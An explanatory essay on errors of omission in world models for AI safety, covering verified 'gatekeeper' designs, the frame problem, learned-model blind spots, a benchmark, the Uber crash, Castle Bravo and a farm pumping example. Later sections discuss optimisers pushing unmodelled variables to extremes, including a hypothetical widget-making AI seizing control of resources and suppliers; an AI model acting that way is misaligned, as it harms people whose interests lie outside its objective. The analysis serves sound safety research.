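# Errors of omission in world models: reviewing what a predictive model leaves out

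## What a world model is and what its reviewers check

A world model is a description of some part of the world that predicts what will happen if someone takes a given action. Engineers write such models by hand, for aircraft controllers and for epidemics, and AI systems now learn them from data or write them as computer programs. Some proposals for using powerful AI safely rely on a world model to predict the results of plans that an AI system finds. People examine the model because they cannot examine every plan. An error of omission is a variable, an agent or a causal channel (a route by which one thing affects another) that matters to safety but is missing from the model. A model can have such an error even when every statement in it is true.

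### World models and planners

At its simplest, a world model takes the current state of an environment and an action, and returns the next state. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, uses this definition and separates the model from the planner, the part of an AI system that searches for the actions whose predicted results score best. In a chess program, the world model is the rules of the game, which determine the position that follows each move. The planner tries out moves under those rules and picks a strong one. To look further ahead, it feeds each predicted position back into the model with another move.

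Outside board games, a system can rarely observe the full state. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a world model in two steps. The model first condenses past observations and actions into an internal state. It then uses that state and a candidate action to produce a probability distribution over what comes next, including the next observation, the reward and any safety cost. The first step can lose information. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact that the safe choice depends on, so the paper distinguishes between what suffices for a task and what suffices for safety. MuZero, a system that plans by tree search in a learned model, illustrates the difference. It predicts rewards, values and promising actions without reconstructing its observations, so its model need not represent a hazard that has no bearing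 on the reward.

Many learned models also contain little that a human reviewer can read. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, notes that these models are not typically designed to represent safety explicitly, and that they often leave out operational assumptions, causal dependencies and safety constraints. A driving model may learn that poor visibility is associated with more collisions without representing how safety changes as visibility worsens. Human review requires a model with parts that people can name and test.

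### The Guaranteed Safe AI architecture

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a family of designs built around a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification defines precisely which outcomes are acceptable, in terms of the world model's variables. For a self-driving car, it might require that the distance to any pedestrian never fall below a certain value. The verifier takes a plan, the model and the specification, and either proves that the plan meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails. A plan goes into effect only if the verifier's result is within a permissible range. The planner may be a neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee does not depend on how the planner found the plan.

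Their Definition 3.1 calls a system Guaranteed Safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee that these components produce under three conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
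3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible it overapproximates them, which means that it predicts a range of outcomes wide enough to include whatever really happens.

An appendix restates the definition in symbols. With S for the set of world states, A for the actions and O for the observations, a world model is a function

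m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

Δ stands for the probability distributions over observations and next states, and P stands for sets of those distributions. A model can therefore return several candidate distributions when its builders cannot commit to one. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (the rule the system uses to choose actions) and a model m. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result is in the permissible set.

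The formulas don't express the third condition, because they relate the policy to m but don't relate m to the world. Wang and colleagues note that a planner that finds no violations in its model may still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event. Since the formulas can't establish whether the model covers every relevant effect, the reviewers have to judge that themselves.

### Why people review the model

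One argument for reviewing the world model is that AI agents produce too much output for people to review directly. They can now write more code in an hour than a human team once produced in months, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme on formal modelling and verification. Nobody can read plans at that rate, but one world model can be used for many plans. People don't need to read the proofs either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof of any length. People still need to review what goes into the proof, and Ammann expects trust to concentrate there, in "the specs and surrounding assumptions".

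A model may also be simpler than the behaviour it helps to judge. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are far easier to write down and inspect than a policy that plays chess well, and that the same is true of the axioms of Euclidean geometry compared with a program that is good at proving theorems from them. They leave it as an empirical question whether this holds in other domains. The rules of chess are also complete by definition, whereas reviewers of a model of an ecosystem or a city have no complete list to check it against.

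How much there is to review depends on the kind of model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the kinds by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the system's implementation |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, such as those in the scientific literature |
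| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human domain experts audit in full |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

One system can mix levels, for example with its sensors at level 5 and its dealings with people much lower. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers can write an accurate enough model of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems wholly by hand, so a machine would have to produce it. At level 2, people compare the result with existing models, which can expose an omission only if one of those models includes what is missing. Level 3 relies most on human reading. Experts who audit a model "in full" go through everything in it, but they can finish without meeting the third condition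 of Definition 3.1, which concerns what the model leaves out.

### The research programme by late 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this architecture since mid-2024 and has since narrowed its aims. Dalrymple launched the £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to combine scientific world models and mathematical proofs in "gatekeeper" AI, which identifies and reduces the safety risks of other AI agents (ARIA, 2025). Nine teams joined the strand on safety-critical applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

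That November, ARIA stopped the programme's machine-learning strand just before applications for its second phase closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities the strand would have developed now seemed likely to emerge without it. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the strand to software tools. It later also dropped the planned second phase of physical applications, though existing projects will run to completion.

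ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the two remaining parts of the programme. One is an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formal models and proofs. The other applies such methods to cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. Ammann now directs the programme, which ends in late 2027, and Dalrymple advises it. In her thesis, Ammann concedes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. So ARIA still funds the mathematics of guaranteed safety, but has given up for now on showing that a gatekeeper can govern powerful AI in the physical world.

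The plan still includes human review. Part of the toolkit funding goes to helping people audit specifications and assumptions, for instance by revealing edge cases and hidden assumptions. The move to cybersecurity changes what they audit. When Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating code from one programming language to another, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a threat model, which lists what an attacker can and cannot do. This is much smaller than a model of an economy, and people built most of what it describes. The record in cybersecurity is encouraging. Ammann cites an American defence project in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attack by testers on real machines, among them a manned helicopter. But Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into some formally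 verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which a proof about the program does not cover.

### Errors of commission and errors of omission

A world model can have two kinds of error. An error of commission is something the model contains but gets wrong, such as a false equation or a bad parameter. If a driving model predicts too short a braking distance on wet roads, the mistake is in a particular formula, and a reviewer who tests that formula against measurements will find it. An error of omission is something the model leaves out, so the reviewer has no formula to test.

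Omissions come in three kinds, and a model of a self-driving car and its surroundings can have all of them.

- **A missing variable.** The model predicts braking distance from speed and rainfall and has no variable for ice.
- **A missing agent.** The model contains cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but no police officer who waves traffic through a junction against the lights.
- **A missing causal channel.** The model contains self-driving cars and human drivers, but no influence of the first on how aggressively the second drive. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss what a million safe test miles can prove: drivers who have grown used to the new cars may start to treat them more roughly.

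The last kind is the hardest to notice from an inventory, because everything concerned is already on it.

Errors of omission are worth distinguishing from errors of commission, even though every omission is logically also a commission. A model with no link between two things in effect sets the strength of that link to zero, which may be false. But the two kinds of error take different work to find. A reviewer can find an error of commission by checking whether an entry in the model is true, but has to think of the missing entry first to find an error of omission.

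Better verification helps with the first task but does little for the second. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes world models as programs. The system accepts a program only after it passes syntax checks, trial runs and tests against declared invariants. Once an accepted program reproduces the declared dynamics exactly, any remaining error lies in the specification or in perception, the step that connects the program's symbols to the world. An undeclared variable is one such error, and a program that lacks it can still pass every check.

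### When leaving something out is an error

Every model leaves things out, and most of these omissions do no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues state that a world model need not be complete. The detail it needs depends on the safety specification and on where the system will operate. A more abstract model can make a specification easier to express and verify, but it loses some accuracy. For example, leaving the passengers' names out of a braking model is a simplification, but leaving out ice is an error if the specification concerns collisions and the car will drive in winter.

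The test is whether the missing factor could change a safety verdict. Wang and colleagues offer a formula that serves the purpose, although they devised it for comparing a reference model with a perturbed or updated one. Let G(M, z, K) be the list of safety-relevant results that a model M gives in state z for a set K of candidate plans: which plans are feasible, how the safest ones rank, how wide the predicted safety margin is. An error is "decision critical" when two models disagree on that list:

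DCE(M, M′) = 1 if G(M, z, K) ≠ G(M′, z, K), and 0 otherwise.

Let M be the model under review and M′ the same model with the missing factor added. Leaving the factor out was a simplification if the result is 0 for every state that may arise and every plan that the planner may consider, and an error of omission if the result is 1 for any of them. The answer depends on K, so an omission that is harmless with one planner can become an error with another that considers a wider range of plans. Nobody can apply the test without having thought of the missing factor, because M′ has to include it.

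A model can leave out how something works and still allow for its effects. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of things a person might do, without any psychology, and requiring the verifier to show that the plan is safe for each of them. For example, a model that allows a pedestrian to step in any direction at any moment doesn't need to include the pedestrian's motives. The omission is harmless provided the set is wide enough, but whether anyone can build models that good for complex settings is disputed.

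People write the safety specification in the world model's variables. If the model has no variable for some harm, the written specification cannot mention that harm. On a literal reading of Definition 3.1, the harm is therefore irrelevant to the specification, and the third condition holds. That would make the condition easiest for the least detailed models to satisfy. The condition is useful only if "the safety specification" means what people want to protect, including anything the model has no variables for. Dalrymple and colleagues come close to this when they require a model detailed enough to express the specifications of interest.

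### The farm and the village

A small example shows these ideas in numbers. The planner on a farm chooses a rate u at which to pump groundwater, anywhere from 0 to 10. The farm's world model predicts the benefit of pumping as

B(u) = 10u − u²/2,

and this formula is correct. A neighbouring village has wells that suffer when the farm pumps hard. The damage, in the same units as the benefit, is

D(u) = 3(u − 4)² when u is above 4, and D(u) = 0 otherwise.

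The farm's model has no variable for the village's wells, so its safety specification cannot limit damage to them. The model contains no error of commission, since its one formula is true. Leaving out the village is an error of omission because the planner can pump at a rate of up to 10. It would be a harmless simplification if the planner could not pump above 4. All past pumping was at a rate of 4 or less, so the farm's records contain no case of a damaged well.

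## How models come to leave things out

The farm's model lacks the village because its author never included it. A model learned from the farm's records would lack it too. Someone who writes a model by hand lists what each action changes and relies on a rule that everything else stays the same. The contents of a learned model depend on what the sensors recorded, what varied in the data and which errors the training procedure penalised.

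### The frame problem

A list of what each action changes is not enough to predict what happens next, because the prediction also depends on what stays the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted computers to reason about actions in formal logic, described this problem in 1969. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* retells their example, in which a person looks up someone's number and telephones them. The axioms covered the results of looking up a number and dialling it, but they did not imply that the two people would end up in conversation. The caller's telephone could have vanished while he was looking up the number, or the other person could have left home. McCarthy and Hayes had to add that the caller still had his telephone and the other person was still at home. The frame problem is how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate statement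 for each fact.

*Actions* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) presents the problem in the situation calculus, the logical language that McCarthy and Hayes used. A model in this language contains actions, such as dropping an object, and facts that can change from one situation to the next, such as whether the object is broken. An effect axiom states what an action changes, for example that dropping a fragile object breaks it. A frame axiom states what an action does not change, such as the colour of an object when it is dropped. Opening a door and electing a new prime minister don't change the object's colour either, and each of those actions needs its own frame axiom to say so.

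A model with 10 actions and 20 facts has 200 action-fact pairs. If each action changes two facts, the author writes effect axioms to describe the changes in 20 pairs and frame axioms to specify that nothing changes in the other 180. Brachman and Levesque estimate the number of frame axioms at twice the number of pairs, or 400 here, because each pair needs one axiom to keep a true fact true and another to keep a false fact false. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 facts, there are 10 million pairs, and in nearly all of them the action leaves the fact unchanged.

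The logician Raymond Reiter found a way to shorten the list. His solution, from 1991, uses one "successor-state axiom" for each fact F:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s)).

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. P covers every way in which an action can make F true, and N every way in which an action can make it false. So F holds after the action if the action makes it true, or if F held before and the action doesn't make it false. Brachman and Levesque give the example of a broken object. An object is broken after an action if and only if one of these holds:

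- the action drops the object, and it is fragile;
- the action sets off a bomb next to it;
- it was already broken, and the action does not repair it.

This one axiom also implies that opening a door or holding an election breaks nothing, because it mentions neither action. The small model now needs 20 successor-state axioms instead of 200 statements. It also needs 10 axioms for when each action is possible and some that keep differently named actions distinct. The length of a successor-state axiom depends on how many actions affect its fact, and usually few do.

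### How ignorance becomes a prediction

Reiter's solution assumes that the author has listed all the conditions under which any action changes the fact, which Brachman and Levesque call a completeness assumption. If the list is incomplete, the model predicts that the missing effect won't occur, rather than making no prediction about it.

Suppose the broken-object axiom omits bombs, and someone sets one off beside a vase. Effect axioms alone don't imply anything about the vase's condition, so a verifier trying to prove that it survives would fail, and someone might then ask why. With the successor-state axiom, the verifier can prove that the vase is still whole because it was whole before and nobody dropped it. Every step of the proof is valid, and the only false premise is that the axiom lists every way an object can break.

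Brachman and Levesque want a systematic way to generate frame axioms partly to prevent "inadvertent omissions". Generating the axioms automatically does stop an author from forgetting one, but that error is inconvenient rather than dangerous, because the model only proves too little. When the frame axioms follow from the list of effects, an author who forgets an effect gets a model that proves something false.

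The farm model needs both a variable for the village's wells and the effect of pumping on them. If the author adds only the variable, the model predicts no damage to the wells at any pumping rate. At a rate of 6, the real damage is 3(6 − 4)² = 12, but the predicted damage is 0. The extended model looks more complete than the original, and its safety specification can now forbid damage to the wells, but a plan to pump at 6 would still meet that specification.

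The language a model is written in can also keep things out. In the basic situation calculus, all change results from named actions, and Brachman and Levesque list the absence of hidden outside actions and unnamed events among its limitations. A second farm that draws on the same water can't affect anything in such a model unless the author names its actions. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* concedes that there may be no uniform way to decide which facts an agent can affect, and suggests that probabilistic methods are promising. A probabilistic model could give the wells a small chance of failing for reasons nobody has listed, but only if it has a variable for the wells.

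### Indirect effects, unlisted preconditions and unlisted things

Actions often have indirect effects, and the problem of representing them is called the ramification problem. Pumping lowers the water table directly, and the lower water table then harms the wells. An author who thinks only about what the pump does may leave out the second effect. Logicians have ways to compile general laws, such as "a shallow well fails when the water table drops below its base", into successor-state axioms, so the author doesn't have to trace every chain of effects. But if the law is missing from the model, the model predicts a falling water table and unharmed wells.

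The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing everything an action needs in order to work. McCarthy's example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However long the list grows, anyone can think of another requirement. Yet a planner needs some rule for when an action is possible. In Brachman and Levesque's example, a robot can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing, the object is not too heavy and the robot is next to it. This rule treats the three conditions as sufficient, so the model predicts that a robot that meets them can pick up the object even if its gripper is greasy.

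Missing preconditions matter most for actions meant to keep a plan safe. Suppose the farm adopts the plan "pump hard, and shut the pump off if the water level in the wells begins to fall". The plan is safe in a model where shutting off the pump always works. If the model omits that the switch needs a telephone connection, a verifier will rely on a safeguard that may not work.

Databases and planning programs often apply a still more general rule, the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement the system cannot derive from its records as false. This works for a railway timetable. If no train is listed at 3:15, none is scheduled, because the railway company decides which trains run and lists them all. The assumption is less reliable for a land register, since people may draw water without registering a well. If the farm's planning system applies it to the register, the system will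 conclude that land with no registered well has no well. The assumption is sound only where somebody controls the list and has a reason to keep it complete.

### The cost of considering everything

Making the planner consider every possible effect doesn't work, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay "Cognitive Wheels" explains why with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. This is an example of the ramification problem, because R1's information includes the bomb's position but R1 has not worked out that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

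The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of its actions before it acts. It has just proved that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and has started a similar proof, when the bomb explodes. The third robot, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes again while the robot sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore.

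*The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* separates the technical frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes raised, from a philosophical one. The technical problem, which Reiter's axioms address, is how to state briefly what an action leaves unchanged. The philosophical problem, which Dennett's robots run into, is how to tell what is worth considering without first considering everything. A planner therefore needs something like the rule "nothing else changes" to finish in time, and any model it can use will leave out almost everything. Someone has to choose what to include, and in a hand-written model the author does.

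### How learned models lose factors

When a model learns from data, people don't have to list effects by hand, but they still decide which sensors to install, where to collect data and which errors to penalise. Each of these decisions can leave a factor out of the model.

The simplest case is a factor that no sensor records. Suppose ice adds 10 metres to a car's braking distance and is present on one winter day in fifty, but is not a variable in the data. A model trained to minimise squared error learns the average effect, so it adds 10/50 = 0.2 metres to every winter prediction. Its predictions are correct on average but 9.8 metres too short on icy days.

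If the missing factor tends to occur together with a recorded one, the model attributes part of its effect to the recorded one. Let the true relation be y = ax + bz plus noise, where the data contain x but not z. A straight line fitted to enough data then has the slope

a + b · cov(x, z) / var(x),

where cov(x, z) measures how far x and z move together and var(x) how much x varies. If x is how far the temperature has dropped and z is ice, the model will find that cold lengthens the braking distance. That works as long as cold and ice go together as they did in training. It fails on a cold, dry road, where the model brakes too early, and on a bridge that freezes before the rest of the road, where it brakes too late. An auditor who tests the slope against new measurements from the same roads will find it accurate, although it is wrong as a statement about what cold does.

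Other factors have a sensor but never vary while it is recording. Suppose the farm installs gauges in the village's wells and trains a model on the readings. The model includes a damage term of the right form, c(u − 4)² for pumping rates u above 4 and zero below, and training has to find c. All past pumping was at 4 or less, so the term is zero in every record and the prediction error is the same whether c is 0, 3 or 300. Another million records at the same rates would not help determine c. A training procedure that favours simple models will set c to 0, although the true value is 3.

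A factor can also vary in the data but have little weight in the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Many models learn by predicting a whole image or state, with errors averaged over all its parts. A distant child might take up 160 pixels of a one-megapixel image, or 0.016%. If every pixel counts equally, replacing the child with road barely increases the loss. Some driving models do omit obstacles when they predict future scenes. Training on reward instead, as with MuZero, would help only if the child affected the reward.

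### ScratchWorld

The same problem affects tests of world models. *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin, 2026) measures it with small programs written in Scratch, a visual programming language in which users stack blocks to make games and animations. Each program is a complete world that the benchmark can rerun from any state with any action to get the exact result, including variables that never appear on the screen.

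In one game, the player moves a basket to catch falling apples. Pressing the right arrow moves the basket, catches an apple, raises the score and changes a penguin's costume, which together alter six of the state's 496 fields. A predictor that copies the old state gets the other 490 right and scores 98.8%. Over longer sequences of actions, on a set of purpose-built programs, copying gets 91.4% of the fields right. Lin's main measure instead gives credit only for naming a field that changed and predicting its new value, so copying scores zero.

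Lin tested seven large language models, including Opus-5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. In one task, the models had to predict whether a named event would occur during a series of actions and identify the chain of rules behind it. The event occurred in 60 of the 120 cases. Across 840 answers, the models predicted an event 12 times (1.4%), and 10 of those predictions were correct. Four of the seven models never predicted an event, and no model identified a correct chain. The models' accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 52.5%, while always answering "no event" would have scored 50%.

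The models seem to follow the rule "nothing else changes" even though nobody wrote it into them. But in most of the experiments, they saw the current state and the action without the program, so they may have missed events because they lacked the rules. In a separate test of single-step predictions, access to the program raised the best score from 30.0% to 55.4%, so missing information explains part of the failure there, but not all of it.

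Not every model favoured "no change" in every task. When Lin altered one condition and asked what would follow, no model did well both on the cases in which nothing changed and on those in which something did. Kimi-K3 was right in only 37.0% of the cases without a change, because it kept predicting changes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right in all of those cases but scored only 19.7% on the cases with a change.

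The benchmark supports only limited conclusions about models that plan. It supplies the actions, so no planner searches for the ones that score best, and Lin did not test world models trained on the dynamics of these programs. The 1.4% figure therefore does not estimate how often such a model would miss an event. Because Scratch supplies a full list of fields, the models could have named the things whose changes they failed to predict. This is a different failure from having no variable for them.

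A developer who picks the world model with the highest overlap between predicted and actual states may pick one that mostly copies the current state. A planner compares actions by their predicted changes, so if the model predicts that a harmful action changes nothing, the planner has no basis for rejecting it.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, reconstructs what the driving system detected and predicted in the last seconds before impact.

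The system sorted each object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. For instance, a vehicle in a lane had the goal of continuing along it. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal, and neither did an object classed as "other", which the system treated as stationary. Whenever the system changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions.

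| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
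| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected the woman in time for the car to stop. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted that she would cross. The NTSB attributed this to a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The car was travelling at 44.8 mph and was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. Even within the system's limits on braking, it could have stopped in about 42 metres, so a correct prediction at that moment would have left enough room.

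The omission was narrower than the NTSB's phrase suggests. The system had a class for pedestrians, and if it steadily classified someone as one, it could use their speed and direction to predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk. But it had no prior expectation that a person would be crossing there. The rule about earlier positions made this worse, because each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving. The treatment of "other" objects resembles the rule "nothing else changes", because the system could not tell what the object was and predicted that it would stay where it was.

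Other decisions contributed to her death. When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed its response for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of false alarms. It was not designed to brake hard if braking could only soften a collision. The car was still going 39 mph just before it hit her. Uber relied on the human operator to intervene, and the NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

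The NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated" risk of the system's limitations. Uber expected the system to fail at times while it was still in development, but the safeguard was an operator it did not supervise effectively. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changes.

### Castle Bravo and lithium-7

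A well-known story about a missing causal channel concerns Castle Bravo, the largest nuclear explosion the United States has set off. The test, at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, had a yield of 15 megatons. Its planners had expected 6, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours and overexposed about 665 residents to radiation, according to *CASTLE BRAVO* (2013), a US defence agency's history of the test.

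The usual explanation is that the designers treated lithium-7, one of the two stable lithium isotopes in the fuel, as inert. When a neutron strikes the other isotope, lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuels fusion. A fast neutron can also make lithium-7 produce tritium, and this reaction releases another neutron, which can produce more tritium from lithium-6. A model without the lithium-7 reaction would predict too small an explosion, just as the farm's model predicts too little harm.

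But Bates and Chadwick (2024) say in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that the explanation is false. Both work at Los Alamos, the laboratory whose scientists supposedly made the mistake. They accept that scientists knew little about the reaction at the time, and they call the treatment of lithium-7 in the calculations of the early 1950s "very crude". The first observation they could find in the literature dates from the month of the test and gave a cross section, a measure of how readily the reaction occurs, of 50 millibarns for one of the routes to tritium. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate of 325 millibarns, close to the modern figure.

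Modern computer codes that include the lithium-7 reactions show that those reactions contributed little to Bravo's yield. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran its own codes on the same problem and got similar results. So for the yield of this device, leaving out lithium-7 would have been closer to a simplification than to an error of omission.

The lithium story appears in internal Los Alamos documents as well as in popular histories. The model had a real gap, its prediction was badly wrong, and the gap would have produced an error in the same direction. These facts made the story plausible but did not establish that the gap caused the error. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the fault lay elsewhere in the calculations, perhaps in the equations of state, which relate a material's pressure to its density and temperature. That would make it an error of commission. Few documents explain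 how the designers resolved the discrepancy, and Bates and Chadwick think the reason for it may never be fully understood.

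## What a capable planner does with a missing factor

The Castle Bravo model had to forecast a single explosion. A planner uses its model to choose among many plans, so an omission can change which plan people carry out as well as make the forecast less accurate. If the model has no variable for something, harming that thing doesn't lower a plan's score. A harmful plan then ranks as high as a harmless one with the same benefits, and the planner may choose it even though everything in the model is correct.

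### The pumping plan

The farm's planner looks for the pumping rate u between 0 and 10 with the highest predicted benefit, B(u) = 10u − u²/2. Extra pumping adds benefit at the rate 10 − u, which stays above zero until u reaches 10. The planner therefore picks u = 10 and predicts a benefit of

B(10) = 100 − 50 = 50.

The farm does get this benefit, but the damage to the village's wells is

D(10) = 3(10 − 4)² = 108,

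so the true result is 50 − 108 = −58. Past practice, at a rate of 4, gave 32 and damaged nothing.

A planner whose model included the wells would maximise B(u) − D(u). Above a rate of 4, the derivative is 10 − u − 6(u − 4), which is zero at u = 34/7, or about 4.86. The planner would therefore recommend only a small increase over past practice, with a true result of about 34.6.

| Pumping rate | Predicted benefit | Damage to wells | True result |
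|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (past practice) | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 4.86 (true best) | 36.8 | 2.2 | 34.6 |
| 6 | 42 | 12 | 30 |
| 8 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 10 (planner's choice) | 50 | 108 | −58 |

The planner has picked the worst rate in its range. A rate drawn at random between 0 and 10 would give a true result of about 11.7 on average. Pumping at 8 instead of 10 would have reduced the farm's gain by only 2 and the village's loss by 60. The search continues until more pumping brings no more predicted benefit, so the last increases add very little to the farm's gain, while each one damages the wells more than the one before.

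Someone who tested the benefit formula after a season of pumping at 10 would find it correct, because the farm had gained exactly the 50 the model predicted.

### When a harder search makes things worse

Searching harder becomes dangerous when the harm a model omits tends to rise with the score it predicts. On the farm, for example, benefit and damage both rise as the pumping rate goes from 4 to 10. Suppose the planner ranks plans by a predicted score M, and each plan also does some unmodelled harm H, so that its true value is M − H. If H is unrelated to M, the top-ranked plan does no more harm on average than a plan picked at random, so a harder search still tends to find a better plan.

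Shared resources are a common cause of this pattern, since water that goes to the crops cannot stay in the wells. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a general version in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014). When a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) adds that people have very little chance of specifying their objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a Go board.

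Russell's "often" leaves room for exceptions. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers an AI system that makes widgets. If the system has to make as many as possible, its best policy is to take control of everything that could become a widget. If it only has to make 15, which efficient production achieves, it seems to have no use for extreme measures. But suppose random events disturb production, and the system's score is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. The expected score is then

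−Var(v) − (E(v) − 15)².

Efficient production makes the second term zero. The first term still rewards anything that makes the output more certain, such as spare capacity or control over suppliers. So a modest target removes one pressure towards extremes but leaves another. How much this matters depends on how far the system can reduce a small remaining uncertainty.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

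*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns Russell's observation into a theorem. In its model, the state of the world consists of L attributes that people care about, and their utility U rises with each attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible. C also rises with each attribute, so the world cannot have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute has a minimum value.

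People give an AI system, which the paper calls the robot, a proxy objective that covers only J of the L attributes. The proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it covers. The robot then changes the world gradually, raising the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. The proof is that if a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy covers. This would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

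An attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes people's utility down to any level one cares to name, however low:

- For every level of utility, the possible states that reach at least that level form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
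- At least one attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough minimum.

Under these conditions, the result holds for every incomplete proxy and every method of optimisation. The compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, the robot can optimise at least one incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Diminishing returns help to satisfy the condition because, if each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses, trade-offs that were worthwhile at first eventually become harmful.

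Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best state gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total utility of 20. If no attribute can go below zero and the system maximises only revenue and engagement, it raises each of these to about 7.07 and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In the paper's simulation, total utility rises at first and later falls below its starting value, whichever two attributes the system maximises.

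Because of the early rise, a short trial of the recommender would show that optimising the proxy helps people. The theorem assumes that the robot pursues one fixed proxy to its limit and that nobody intervenes. If people can switch the robot off or change its objective along the way, harm is no longer guaranteed.

### From a missing objective to a missing variable

The theorem is about factors missing from the objective, whereas the village's wells are missing from the farm's world model, but both gaps have the same effect on how a planner ranks its plans. Suppose people's utility is U(x, z), where x is the variables that the model contains and z is those it lacks. The planner cannot predict changes in z. At best, it can leave z at its present value z₀ and compute U(x, z₀), which applies the rule "nothing else changes" again. This score depends only on x, so the planner ranks plans as if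 z were not in the objective. Adding "spare the village's wells" to the farm's objective would therefore not change the ranking while the model has no wells.

In discussing remedies, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same function, with the missing attributes fixed at their initial values. They show that it equals true utility in every state where those attributes have not changed, so the planner's score is wrong only when a plan changes an attribute the model omits.

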